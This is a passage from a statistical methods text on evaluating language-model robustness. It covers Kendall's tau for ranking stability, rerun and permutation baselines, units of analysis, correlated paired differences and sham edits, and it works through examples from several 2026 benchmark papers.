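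Rho is usually further from zero than tau for the same data, so the two need different cut-offs. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, report both for several rankings of nine chatbots. Two of these rankings have a tau of 0.89 and a rho of 0.97 with the reference ranking, so they would pass a cut-off of 0.9 on rho but fail it on tau.

### The rankings of all 23 models

Kostić and colleagues call two rankings strictly equivalent if tau is above 0.9 and moderately equivalent if it is above 0.8. Their results are below. The number of reversed pairs, out of 253, is calculated from the rounded tau, assuming no ties.

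| Benchmark | Change | Tau | Lower 95% bound | Pairs reversed | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 2–3 | Strict |
| SQuAD | Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.83 | 9 | Moderate |
| AMEGA | Synonyms | 0.89 | 0.80 | 14 | Moderate |
| MMLU | Syntax | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1 | Strict |
| SQuAD | Syntax | 0.87 | 0.75 | 16–17 | Neither |
| AMEGA | Syntax | 0.87 | 0.75 | 16–17 | Neither |

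The verdicts make sense only if the cut-offs apply to the lower confidence bound. SQuAD's tau of 0.93 after the synonym changes is above the 0.9 cut-off, but the paper does not count it as strict agreement because its lower bound is 0.83. Similarly, a tau of 0.87 is above the 0.8 cut-off, but its lower bound of 0.75 is not.

This is a sensible, cautious rule for declaring a ranking stable, but not a good one for declaring it unstable, because the true tau could still be above 0.8 when the lower bound is 0.75. Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. That seems too strong, at least for the ranking as a whole, because the syntactic changes reversed about 6% of the pairs on SQuAD and AMEGA, though the data are too limited to rule out a larger share.

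In the printed AMEGA scores, 236 pairs keep their order after the syntactic changes, 14 reverse and 3 are tied in one of the conditions. Tau-a and tau-b are both 0.88, close to the paper's 0.87. The difference is probably due to rounding, since a corrupted score calculated from two rounded numbers can be wrong by 0.1.

A standard error for tau can also be calculated by hand:

1. For each model, count the pairs it belongs to that keep their order, subtract those that reverse, and divide by n − 1.
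2. Find the standard deviation of these n values.
3. Double it and divide by √n.

For AMEGA the standard deviation is 0.121. If the 23 models are independent, the standard error is 2 × 0.121/√23, or 0.05, and the lower 95% bound is about 0.78. The paper's bootstrap bound is slightly lower, at 0.75, which is plausible because tau cannot exceed 1, so its sampling distribution has a longer tail towards lower values.

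### A wide field of models raises tau

In 186 of the 253 AMEGA pairs, the clean scores are more than 2 points apart, so these pairs were unlikely to reverse, and none did. All 14 reversals and all three ties are among the other 67 pairs. For those 67, the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total, is (50 − 14)/67, or 0.54.

The choice of models therefore has a large effect on tau. Without the six weakest models, whose clean scores are below 31, there would be 136 pairs, of which 13 reverse and 3 are tied, and tau-a would be 0.79 instead of 0.88. Adding more very weak models would raise it.

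If the scores are roughly normal, there is a simple approximation for the share of pairs that reverse:

share reversed ≈ s/(πσ)

Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and σ is the standard deviation of the scores across models. The exact share is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between clean and corrupted scores, and arccos(ρ) is close to s/σ when the changes are small. Halving σ doubles the share of reversals. For AMEGA, s is 0.70 and σ is 5.8, which gives 3.8%, but the actual share was 5.5%. The formula underestimates this share because 17 of the 23 models score between 32 and 40, while a few weak ones increase σ.

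The formula for tau does not include the mean drop, so MMLU can have both the largest average loss, from synonyms, and a tau of 0.98. All 18 models with clean scores above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, and these losses differed little compared with most of the gaps between the models' scores. Only two pairs of models switch order in the printed scores, with GPT-4.1-mini overtaking GPT-OSS-20b and gemma-3-4b-it overtaking Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

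Heineman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared benchmarks. They measured the spread of models' scores on each benchmark and how much scores varied randomly near the end of training. Neither measure predicted decision accuracy well alone, but the ratio of spread to variation had a correlation of 0.79 with it.

The scoring rule can affect tau as much as the choice of models. Kostić and colleagues score SQuAD in three ways but report one tau for each corruption. The tau of 0.87 for syntax seems to come from the semantic similarity score, since GPT-4.1-Nano's reported fall from 8th to 12th place after the synonym changes matches only that score. After the syntactic changes, the printed similarity scores contain 13 reversals and 3 ties, for a tau of about 0.89. The ranking by F1, a word-overlap score, is more stable, with only 6 reversals for the same answers and a tau of about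 0.95. Most models' similarity scores lie between 91 and 97, so small changes easily reorder them.

Researchers who report tau for the full set of models should also report it for the models a reader might realistically choose between, such as those within a few points of the best. They should define that group before looking at the corrupted scores. On AMEGA, the top six models have a tau of 0.60, which describes the risk to someone choosing among them much better than the full set's 0.87.

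### Why a test against zero says little

Statistical software usually prints a p-value with tau. The null hypothesis is that the clean and corrupted rankings are unrelated, so every order of the systems is equally likely on corrupted inputs. We wouldn't expect a few typos to make the ranking random, so rejecting this hypothesis is a very weak result.

Under the null hypothesis, tau has a mean of zero and a variance of

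2(2n + 5)/[9n(n − 1)]

For 23 models, tau has a standard deviation of 0.15 under the null hypothesis, so a tau of 0.30 is significant at the 0.05 level. But at that value about 89 of the 253 pairs of models have reversed order, which is too many to call the ranking stable.

In a small study, even strong agreement may not be statistically significant. Among the top six models on AMEGA, 80% of the pairs kept their order, which gives a tau of 0.60. The p-value is still 0.14, because 98 of the 720 possible orders of six models have a tau at least that far from zero. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark that ranks 20 language models by the cultural values in their answers, treats better-than-chance agreement as a minimum requirement. It also compares the observed agreement with the highest value the study's design allows.

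### Reruns and shuffled labels

A more useful baseline for the observed tau is the value the study would produce if the corruption had no effect. This value is usually below 1 because closely matched models can swap ranks by chance.

Rerunning the clean condition gives this baseline directly. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 language models by the speed, memory use and energy consumption of the programs they write. It also checks whether the time allowed for each measurement affected the ranking of C# programs. The median tau was 0.82 between single runs with different time budgets, which corresponds to 9% of pairs being reversed, and 0.83 between single runs with the same budget. Nearly all the disagreement was therefore ordinary measurement noise, though without the same-budget runs it would have looked like an effect of the budget.

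*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a similar method. It tests embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. A language model rewrites the test texts in eight ways, three times each. On the English data, with 11 models and 19 data sets, the average tau between the rankings on the original and rewritten texts is 0.555, so about 22% of model pairs switch order. For every type of rewrite, the rankings from two runs agree more closely with each other than with the original ranking, so random variation in the rewriting is not the main reason the ranking changes.

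Backtranslation, which translates a text into another language and back, can serve as a reference point because it is meant to change the text very little. Its average tau on the English data is 0.80, compared with 0.49 for expanding the text and 0.37 for a rewrite that mixes languages within a task. A corruption with a tau of 0.80 on these data sets would disrupt the ranking no more than backtranslation does.

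When each condition has been run only once, a shuffle test can provide the baseline. Rua and colleagues used one to test whether the programming language affects which model writes the fastest code. The average tau between the rankings for two languages was 0.50. They then shuffled the language labels within each problem and ranked the models again, which gave an average tau of 0.72. The rankings for different languages agreed on about 75% of pairs of models, compared with the 86% or so expected if they differed only because the number of problems was limited (p < 0.001).

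The same method works for a clean and a corrupted condition:

1. For each question, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the clean and corrupted scores, and make the same swap for every model.
2. Recalculate each model's two averages, rank the models in each condition, and find tau.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often tau is as low as the observed value.

A drop that every model shares has little effect on this test, because each swap applies to all the models. The test needs scores for individual questions, which many papers do not publish.

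Resampling the questions instead tests whether another set of similar questions would produce the same ranking. Klein and colleagues did this for 52 image classifiers, ranked by how closely their mistakes matched people's. They resampled the data 10,000 times and compared each new ranking with the original, which gave the average tau of 0.88. About 80 of the 1,326 pairs of classifiers therefore change order in a typical resample. This probably understates how much rankings vary, because the original ranking is also based on a sample. Comparing two resamples with each other is a better way to estimate how well two separate studies would agree.

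A clean and a corrupted ranking normally use the same questions, so chance in the choice of questions affects both in mostly the same way. If the tau between them is lower than the tau between rankings from two resamples of the questions, the corruption changes the order more than a new set of questions would. If it is higher, the corruption may still have a real effect, but a new set of questions would change the order more.

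Kostić and colleagues do not report a second run on the clean inputs, so it is unclear how many of the three reversals among the top six on AMEGA would have occurred without corruption. The clean scores in those three pairs differed by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 points out of 50.

### A bound chosen in advance

Researchers can also decide before a study how much disagreement between rankings they would accept. Han and Kim did this when testing language models as judges in place of human voters. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and had five language models judge the same answers. They then ranked the nine chatbots by the human votes and by each judge's verdicts. Before collecting the main results, they preregistered the hypothesis that the median tau between the judges' rankings and the human one would be above 0.8.

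The median tau was 0.667, with a 95% interval from 0.556 to 0.722. This was below the bound, so the hypothesis failed. Two judges had a tau of 0.889, two had 0.667 and one had 0.167. Leaving out the worst judge raised the median to 0.778, which was still below the bound.

Nine systems form only 36 pairs, and each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.056, so tau exceeds 0.8 only if no more than 3 pairs are reversed. The best two judges disagreed with the human ranking on 2 pairs, the next two on 6, and the worst on 15. A handful of pairs, most likely between chatbots of similar quality, therefore separates a clear pass from a clear failure.

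Han and Kim also asked whether careless judging could explain the results. For each judge, they simulated verdicts with the same rate of ties and the same rate of agreement with the human votes, but placed the disagreements at random. Every observed tau, even the 0.167, was within the 95% range of these simulations, so one could not tell from the ranking alone whether a judge was biased or merely noisy.

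The individual verdicts showed that GPT-6 Luna, the judge with the lowest tau, scored Anthropic's chatbots 0.245 higher than the human voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A low tau after a corruption also has more than one possible explanation. The corruption may affect some models much more than others, or the scores may just be noisy and the models close together. To tell which, we need the differences for individual models and questions.

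A lower bound on tau is easier to choose when it is expressed as the share of model pairs that reverse order. Without ties, a tau of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs reverse, and 0.8 means 10%. With 23 models, tau stays above 0.9 if at most 12 pairs reverse, and above 0.8 if at most 25 do. Both values are arbitrary, and a bound that suits a broad survey of models would be too lenient for choosing among the best three.

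### Different corruptions and the top of the list

Two corruptions can change a ranking differently even when tau with the clean ranking is the same. Among the top six models on AMEGA, that tau is 0.60 after the syntactic changes and after the synonym changes. Each corruption reverses three pairs, but only one of those pairs is the same in both cases (Qwen3-235B overtakes GPT-5-Nano), and the two corrupted rankings have a tau of only 0.47 with each other. Most of the difference comes from Gemini-2.5-flash, which lost 0.1 points with synonyms and 1.1 with syntax, so it is second in the synonym ranking and fifth in the syntactic one.

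Klein and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale, using Spearman's rho instead of tau. They ranked 52 classifiers under each of 17 image corruptions and compared the rankings for every pair of corruptions. The rankings agree closely for some pairs but not for others. All the correlations are significantly above zero, but with 52 classifiers a rho of about 0.27 is enough for significance. A single robustness ranking, averaged over all the corruptions, would hide the disagreement.

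Close agreement between model rankings under two corruptions can also be misleading, since strong models tend to stay strong whatever happens to the input. To find out whether the same models are fragile under both corruptions, a researcher should rank them by how much their scores drop. If possible, the drops for each corruption should be measured against a separate clean run. Otherwise a model with a lucky clean score will seem to lose a lot under both corruptions, and the rankings will agree for that reason alone.

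Ordinary tau gives a swap between first and second place the same weight as a swap between the bottom two. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, try to predict which image classifiers will do best on unfamiliar data without using the correct labels. They report a weighted tau alongside rho because the weighted tau is useful for selecting the best system.

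A common version of weighted tau weights each pair of systems by the sum of their reciprocal ranks, so the pair in first and second place has a weight of 1 + 1/2 and the pair in fifth and sixth has a weight of 1/5 + 1/6. With six systems, swapping the top two gives a weighted tau of 0.76 and swapping the bottom two gives 0.94, while ordinary tau is 0.87 either way. For the top six models on AMEGA after the syntactic changes, weighted tau is 0.77, higher than the ordinary tau of 0.60 because the first two models keep their places.

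Unlike unweighted tau, weighted tau doesn't translate into a share of pairs, and it depends on the choice of weights. Reporting whether the top model changed and by how much it leads is usually clearer for someone who needs to pick one model. GPT-OSS-120b is first on AMEGA in all three conditions. Its lead over the runner-up is only 0.2 points on the clean questions, 1.1 after the syntactic changes and 1.3 after the synonym changes.

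### Tau as a test for a trend

Tau can also measure how consistently a score falls as a corruption gets stronger. The researcher applies the corruption at several strengths and computes tau between strength and score. A pair of strengths is concordant if the stronger corruption has the higher score, so a tau of −1 means that every increase in strength lowered the score.

*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses tau in this way to look for signs that language models have memorised benchmark questions. The models must translate questions about a database into SQL queries. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and the researchers ranked them from 1 to 10 by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original's. They then calculated tau between this rank and the change in accuracy.

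On three benchmarks from 2018 and 2019, tau was typically between −0.6 and −0.95 for the six models tested. On BIRD, a benchmark from 2023, it was between about −0.46 and −0.11. Safarzadeh and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of memorisation, since the older questions have had more time to enter training data. Distant paraphrases may instead be less faithful, although human checks of 100 questions from the oldest benchmark found no such pattern. The comparison also covers only four benchmarks, which differ in other ways besides age.

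The confidence intervals are a weaker part of the study. Safarzadeh and colleagues computed them by resampling the ten pairs of rank and accuracy change with replacement. This shows how much tau depends on which ranks are included, but it does not directly capture the uncertainty in each accuracy figure. Resampling the questions and recalculating all ten accuracies would capture that uncertainty.

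A permutation test is a simple alternative when there is one score per level. If corruption strength had no effect, every order of the scores would be equally likely. Five levels, including the clean condition, give 5! = 120 possible orders. One is a perfect decline and one is a perfect rise, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/120, or 0.017. With four levels, it is 2/24, or 0.083, so no two-sided result can be significant at the 0.05 level. A one-sided test, if planned in advance, lowers the four-level minimum to 1/24, or 0.042.

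With five levels, a two-sided test is significant at the 0.05 level only if the trend is perfect. Four of the 120 possible orders differ from a perfect decline by one swap of neighbouring levels, and they have a tau of −0.8 and a p-value of 10/120, or 0.083. With ten levels, tau must be about −0.51 or lower for a decline to be significant, so even the strongest trend on BIRD narrowly misses significance.

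Tau measures how consistent a decline is, and says nothing about its size. In this invented example, model A loses less than half a point in total and model B collapses at the highest strength:

| Strength | 0 (clean) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Tau | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80.0 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.6 | −1 | 0.017 |
| Model B | 80.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 79.0 | 40.0 | −0.6 | 0.23 |

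Model B is obviously less robust. The scores at each level should therefore always accompany tau.

A regression slope is the usual alternative because it takes the size of the changes into account. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) use one in *Noise-Response Calibration*, a stress test for language models that act as judges or labellers. They add increasing amounts of noise to the input, run the model five times at each level, fit a straight line to the scores, and use a one-sided t-test to check whether the slope is negative. If performance does not fall as the input gets worse, they take this as a warning that the model may be relying on shortcuts or memorised associations.

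GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell significantly on all four text data sets when the researchers added typos and deleted words. With numerical tables, performance fell significantly in only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks. The noise may have had little effect on some of the other tasks because, for example, it changed only numerical columns and the task depended mostly on categories.

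Khomiakov and Frellsen's hypothesis is that performance never improves as noise increases, and falls at least once. A significant negative slope does not establish this, as they acknowledge, because a fitted line can slope downwards even if performance rises between two levels. A straight line can also miss a decline that is not linear. Tau handles curved declines better because it uses only the order of the levels, but only a tau of exactly −1 shows that performance fell at every step.

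Repeated runs make tau more useful for this purpose. Five runs at each of five levels give 25 scores and 300 pairs, of which 250 compare different levels. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test uses these 250 pairs and can reach p-values far below 2/120. It assumes that the 25 scores are independent, which is doubtful if every run uses the same questions. Shuffling the strength labels within each question avoids that assumption and allows far more than 120 arrangements.

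## What counts as an independent pair

Paired tests assume that the pairs are independent, but most robustness studies have far fewer independent pairs than rows of data. Suppose a researcher asks 23 models 1,000 questions, words each question in five ways, and samples four answers to each wording. That makes 460,000 scores, but the relevant sample size could be 1,000, 23 or 5, depending on whether the researcher wants to generalise to new questions, new models or new paraphrases.

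### Units and the claims they support

The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one observation in a test. Choosing a unit means treating the observed units as a sample from a larger population, and the result applies to that population:

| Unit | The result generalises to | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Other questions like those in the benchmark | The model and the method of corruption |
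| Paraphrase or corruption template | Other wordings produced in the same way | The model and the questions |
| Repeated answer | The model's average behaviour on the same input | The model and the exact input |
| Training seed | Other models trained by the same method | The training data and the questions |
| Model | Other models like those tested | The questions and the corrupted texts |

A hundred answers to one question can give strong evidence that a typo changes how a model answers that question, but no evidence about other questions. The usual remedy is to average the scores within each unit (here, the question) before testing, so that each unit contributes one difference.

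*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares research proposals written by four language models. Each model wrote a proposal for each of 200 small sets of papers, which gave six pairs of proposals per set and 1,200 pairs in all. A fifth model judged every pair twice, once in each order. The paper counts each pair as one observation because both judgments concern the same two texts.

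Even the 1,200 pairs are not independent, since each proposal appears in three of them. Resampling the 200 sets of papers instead of the pairs made the confidence intervals 11–27% wider, equivalent to losing about 20–40% of the data. The ranking of the four models still stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

### What correlation costs

Suppose there are n differences, each with variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

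variance of the mean = σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the differences are independent, ρ is 0 and the formula reduces to σ²/n. With 50 differences and a correlation of 0.1, the factor in brackets is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 50 differences are equivalent to 50/5.9, or about 8.5, independent ones. Doubling the sample to 100 raises this to only 9.2, and at this correlation no sample can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ = 10 independent differences.

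An ordinary test would miss this completely. It would also underestimate σ, because correlated differences lie closer together than independent ones. Overall, the standard error would be too small by a factor of

√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ)]

which is 2.56 in this example. For normally distributed differences, a paired t-test at the 0.05 threshold would reject a true null hypothesis about 44% of the time.

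The correlation in these formulas is between the differences, not the scores. It arises when something shifts many of the differences in the same direction, such as an awkward paraphrase given to every model.

### Helm and Priebe's test with two identical products

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, measured how badly this can affect the signed-rank test. They studied simulated market research, in which a language model plays many invented shoppers, or personas, and answers yes or no to questions about buying a product. Because wording affects the answers, the researcher writes several paraphrases of each message, shows them all to every persona and averages each persona's answers. Each persona then has one average for message A and one for message B, which looks like ideal data for a paired test.

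Their statistical model describes the log-odds that persona i says yes to paraphrase j of message A as

logit(p) = persona's own preference + u + e

Here u is the effect of paraphrase j on every persona, and e is an effect specific to this persona and paraphrase. Message B has the same form plus a constant, which is the real difference between the messages. The parameter ρ is the share of the wording variance that comes from u. If ρ is above zero, a paraphrase that makes one persona keener tends to make the others keener too.

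Helm and Priebe measured the tests' Type I error rate by splitting 50 paraphrases of a message about buying sneakers into two halves. Both halves described the same product, so any significant preference between them was an error. At a nominal level of 5%, the sign test and the signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis more than 80% of the time in some settings.

This happens because one half of the paraphrases is usually a little more appealing than the other by chance. Most personas then lean toward that half, and the tests count each persona as independent evidence. Helm and Priebe could estimate ρ in nine language models, and their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 0.48. If we ignore random variation in the answers, ρ is also the correlation between two personas' differences, so at ρ = 0.45 a survey of 50 personas gives about as much information as two independent personas. Asking each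 question more often makes false alarms more frequent, because it removes random noise that was partly hiding the correlation.

The model as printed has a problem because it gives both messages the same u for paraphrase j. These shared effects would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, and the sign test would be valid. They do not cancel in the sneaker experiment, because the two halves contain different paraphrases. The paper's proof that the sign test is invalid therefore needs separate wording effects for the two messages. The proof does not cover the signed-rank test, so the evidence about that test comes from the experiment.

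### Flipping signs by paraphrase

Helm and Priebe solve this by making the paraphrase the unit. For each paraphrase number, they average the difference between the two messages over all personas and repeats, then apply the sign-flip permutation test to these averages. Each random sign therefore applies to all personas at once.

With 50 personas, this test rejected in 2–8% of the sneaker comparisons, depending on the language model and the number of paraphrases and repeats. The sign test rejected in 31–72% of them. These ranges leave out the smallest model, which answered yes to everything.

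The permutation test also changes how a researcher should spend a fixed budget. With N personas, M paraphrases and R repeats, the noise in the average difference has roughly this form:

a/M + b/(NM) + c/(NMR)

The constants a, b and c stand for shared wording effects, wording effects specific to a persona, and random variation between answers. Only more paraphrases can reduce the first term. For Ministral 14B, with 50 personas, five paraphrases and 20 repeats, the power to detect a real difference between sneakers and boots was 49%. With 20 paraphrases and five repeats, which needs the same number of queries, power was 100%. With five paraphrases and five repeats, increasing the personas from 10 to 50 only raised power from 47% to 49%.

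Part of the advantage of 20 paraphrases should come from the test itself. Five paraphrases allow only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and an exact test can never reject at the 0.05 level. Helm and Priebe still obtained 49% power with five, perhaps because their code shuffles all ten paraphrases between the two messages, which allows 252 arrangements, instead of flipping five signs. Anyone who follows the procedure as published needs at least six paraphrases, and preferably many more.

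### One corruption template for every question

The same problem can occur in a corruption study, where questions correspond to personas and corruption templates to paraphrases. Suppose a researcher tests the effect of irrelevant context by putting the same sentence about the weather before each of 1,000 questions. If that sentence happens to lower accuracy on many questions, McNemar's test or the signed-rank test will probably detect the drop. The result is valid for that sentence but is very weak evidence about irrelevant context in general, because the study contains only one example of it.

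Nothing in the data would reveal the problem. An effect shared by all 1,000 questions looks exactly like a real average effect, so the researcher has to vary the template to find out how much depends on it. In this invented example, six different sentences change accuracy on the same 1,000 questions by −4.1, −0.6, +1.2, −2.8, +0.4 and −3.1 percentage points, for a mean of −1.5. If each sentence switches about 10% of the outcomes, treating the 6,000 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.41 points and a p-value of 0.0002. With the sentence as the unit, the standard error is 0.87 points. The t-test then gives a p-value of 0.15, and flipping the six signs gives 0.19. (The sign flips also need the symmetry discussed earlier.)

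The questions are a sample too. To generalise to new sentences and new questions, a bootstrap can resample both, keeping all the answers to a question together.

A template matters much less when the program corrupts each question separately. Random typos fall in different places in every question, so the corrupted questions share little. The synonym changes in the 23-model study by Kostić and colleagues are an intermediate case. Llama 3.3 70B generated different synonyms for each question, but they all reflect that model's tendencies, such as how often it replaces technical terms. McNemar's test on those questions supports a claim about synonyms generated by this rewriter with this prompt. Repeating the test with a second rewriter would show how far the result extends.

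### Several versions of the same question

Brittlebench lets us estimate how much information extra versions of a question add. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness and found that changes between versions of the same question accounted for about half of it in most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The share was more than half on two of the benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA.

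The remaining share is roughly the correlation between two versions of the same question. If it is 0.5, ten versions of a question count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, separate questions. A benchmark of 200 questions in ten versions would have 2,000 rows but estimate accuracy about as precisely as 364 separate questions. At a correlation of 0.75, ten versions count as only 1.3 questions.

This differs from Helm and Priebe's advice to spend the budget on paraphrases because every persona in their survey read the same paraphrases, whereas a paraphrase in a benchmark usually belongs to one question. The general rule is to add more of whatever the scores share.

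The share due to wording is also easy to overinterpret because it combines run-to-run noise, consistent harm (such as typos that lower accuracy on most questions) and unpredictable changes in either direction.

Differences from several versions of a question are also correlated because they all subtract the same clean score. If the clean run was lucky, every corrupted version will seem to do worse. When the noise is independent and equally large in every run, this alone gives the differences a correlation of 0.5. Splitting a fixed number of runs evenly between clean and corrupted versions makes the average difference much less noisy. With ten runs for a question, one clean and nine corrupted runs give the average difference a noise variance of 1 + 1/9 = 1.11 times that of a single run, while five of each give 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4 times.

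### Models as observations

Kostić and colleagues' signed-rank tests use 23 models as the sample, including at least four from Google's Gemma 3 series and six from OpenAI. Models in the same series share training data, methods and often weaknesses, so a corruption that harms one will probably harm the others. If the 23 models formed five equal families, with a correlation of 0.5 between the paired differences within each family, they would provide about as much information as eight independent models.

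All 23 models also read the same corrupted texts. A clumsy rewrite of a medical question could lower every model's score, even for models from unrelated companies. On AMEGA, the syntactic changes lowered scores by an average of 0.55 points, with a t-test p-value of 0.0011. If the differences for every pair of models had a correlation of just 0.09, correcting for it would raise the p-value above 0.05.

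One average per model is not enough to estimate that correlation. With the scores for individual questions, a researcher could resample the questions, keeping all 23 models' answers to each question together, and recalculate the average drop each time. On AMEGA it would be safer to resample the 20 clinical cases, since the questions within a case are related. The resulting interval describes how the average drop for these 23 models would vary with new cases, which is often what readers want to know. It does not assume that the models are a random sample.

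Generalising to new models is harder. Averaging the differences within each model family avoids counting related models as separate evidence, but with five families the smallest possible two-sided signed-rank p-value is 0.0625. Reporting the average drop for each family, and checking whether the conclusion holds when any one family is left out, is usually more informative than a test.

### Two studies that define pairs differently

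In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) trained code-writing models further on examples with typos, synonyms and rephrased sentences. They measured robustness as the share of correct solutions lost when the task description was corrupted. A signed-rank test on 120 pairs, each comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version, gave a p-value of 1.97 × 10⁻²¹.

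There were only six base models. The 120 pairs probably came from comparing each model with five fine-tuned versions on four kinds of corrupted test (6 × 5 × 4). Each base model's result on a test would then appear in five pairs. Two of the six base models are the same CodeLlama release loaded at different numerical precision.

The improvement is clear, because training on corrupted examples cut the average loss from 78% to 8%. But with six base models, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, even if all six improve. Counting the two CodeLlama versions as one model raises that minimum to 0.0625. The reported p-value is about 19 orders of magnitude smaller because the test counts the same models many times.

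The choice of pair matters more when the effect is smaller. Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on corrupted examples gives more robustness than the same training on clean ones. For models trained on a mixture of corruptions, the p-value was 0.00085 with 24 pairs pooled from the four kinds of test, but 0.16 on the mixed test alone, with one pair per model. The benefit may be larger on some of the other tests, but much of the difference between the p-values probably comes from counting each model four times.

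Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, define their pairs more explicitly. They compare ways of labelling the training data for models that predict which code changes will introduce security flaws. The statistical design is similar, although the inputs are not corrupted. Each pair is two results for the same type of model, software project and random seed that differ only in how the training data were labelled. The study has six types of model, two projects (OpenSSL and the Linux kernel) and five seeds.

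The authors seem to have averaged over the seeds before testing. In one comparison, the recommended labelling method won 83% of the pairs and tied in the rest, with a p-value of 0.0010. Ten wins and no losses give a one-sided p-value of 1/1,024, which matches. Ten is 83% of 12, so there must have been 12 pairs, not 60. Averaging was the right choice because the seeds only repeat the training of the same model on the same project.

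For a second task, Tran and colleagues also matched pairs by inspection budget. The models rank code changes by risk, and the score is the share of flawed changes found when developers inspect the top 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. The win percentages are multiples of 1/60, which implies that each budget counted as a separate pair. Matching on the budget makes each comparison fair, but the five comparisons are not independent because a flawed change found in the top 5% is also in every larger group, so the scores from one ranking overlap heavily. Averaging over the budgets would have left 12 pairs, as in the other task.

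Those 12 pairs still come from only two projects, OpenSSL and Linux. They can support a claim about how several types of model perform on those projects, but hardly a claim about software in general.

### Run-to-run noise

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang separates prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from using one set of questions instead of another:

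total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

Rerunning a benchmark measures only the prediction noise. Wang gives the example of two models that each repeat their own answers exactly on every run of 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Reruns would reproduce the gap exactly, but the number right on a new set of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 5, so a gap of two is weak evidence that one model is better. The same doubt applies when a corruption lowers a perfectly repeatable model's score by two answers out of 100. Reruns are enough only when no other questions matter, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions.

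Averaging K answers per question divides the prediction variance by K and leaves the data variance unchanged. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and found that the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per question would therefore make the two standard errors about equal and cut the total to about a quarter. After that, adding questions would reduce the total more than adding answers per question.

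The simplest way to check for prediction noise is to run the clean inputs twice and analyse the second run as if it were the corrupted condition. This check matters most for measures that count changes in both directions, such as the share of answers that switch. If 12% of answers switch after a corruption and 9% switch between two clean runs, the corruption accounts for much less than the full 12%. Noise affects the average drop less, because random gains and losses tend to cancel.

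### Comparing whole answers

Free-text answers need a different baseline, since two answers can have different words and the same meaning. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use the similarity between clean answers for this purpose:

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the corrupted one.
2. Use an embedding model to measure how similar in meaning each clean answer is to every other clean answer.
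3. Measure how similar each clean answer is to each corrupted-input answer.
4. Calculate how far apart these two distributions of similarity are.
5. Pool the 2k answers, label a random half of them "clean", and repeat steps 2 to 4 many times to get a p-value.

With 20 answers per prompt, there are 190 similarities between clean answers and 400 between clean answers and corrupted-input answers. All 590 similarities come from 40 answers, so one strange answer affects dozens of them. Rauba and colleagues therefore shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, which are too strongly correlated to treat as independent.

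The result applies to one prompt. Sampling more answers makes the test better at detecting a change on that prompt, even a trivial change, but provides no information about other prompts. A significant result also doesn't mean that the answers got worse; an analyst still has to score them to find that out.

### Sham edits

A drop in score can come from the intended corruption or from a side effect of editing, and a clean rerun cannot show which. A language model that replaces words with synonyms may also change the punctuation, shorten the sentence or make the style more like its own. A sham edit resembles the corruption but should not affect the score. For the synonym study, the same rewriter could make equally visible edits that a human checker has confirmed to be harmless. If accuracy were 80% on the original questions, 78.5% after the sham edits and 75% after the synonym changes, the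 synonyms would account for about 3.5 of the 5 points lost.

In the study of research proposals, Wang and colleagues used sham edits to test their judge. They took 20 proposals and inserted a subtle defect into one part of each, such as the measurement that would decide the experiment. They also rewrote the same part in a similar style without damaging it. The judge compared the original with each version, in both orders. Their sham-adjusted preference is

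P(original wins against the defective version) − P(original wins against the sham version)

The average over three kinds of defect was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.68. Every comparison with a sham version was a tie, so rewriting alone did not seem to influence the judge, and the adjustment was zero.

The 40 ties for each kind of defect come from 20 proposals judged in two orders. If each proposal counts once, zero wins in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Treating the 40 judgments as independent would give a limit of 7%, which is too low. Even at 14%, sham edits could explain only a small part of the judge's preference for the original.

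Researchers need to establish that a sham edit is harmless without looking at its effect on the score. If they kept only the sham edits that left the score unchanged, the control would always appear to succeed.

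## Sample size, significance thresholds and repeated testing

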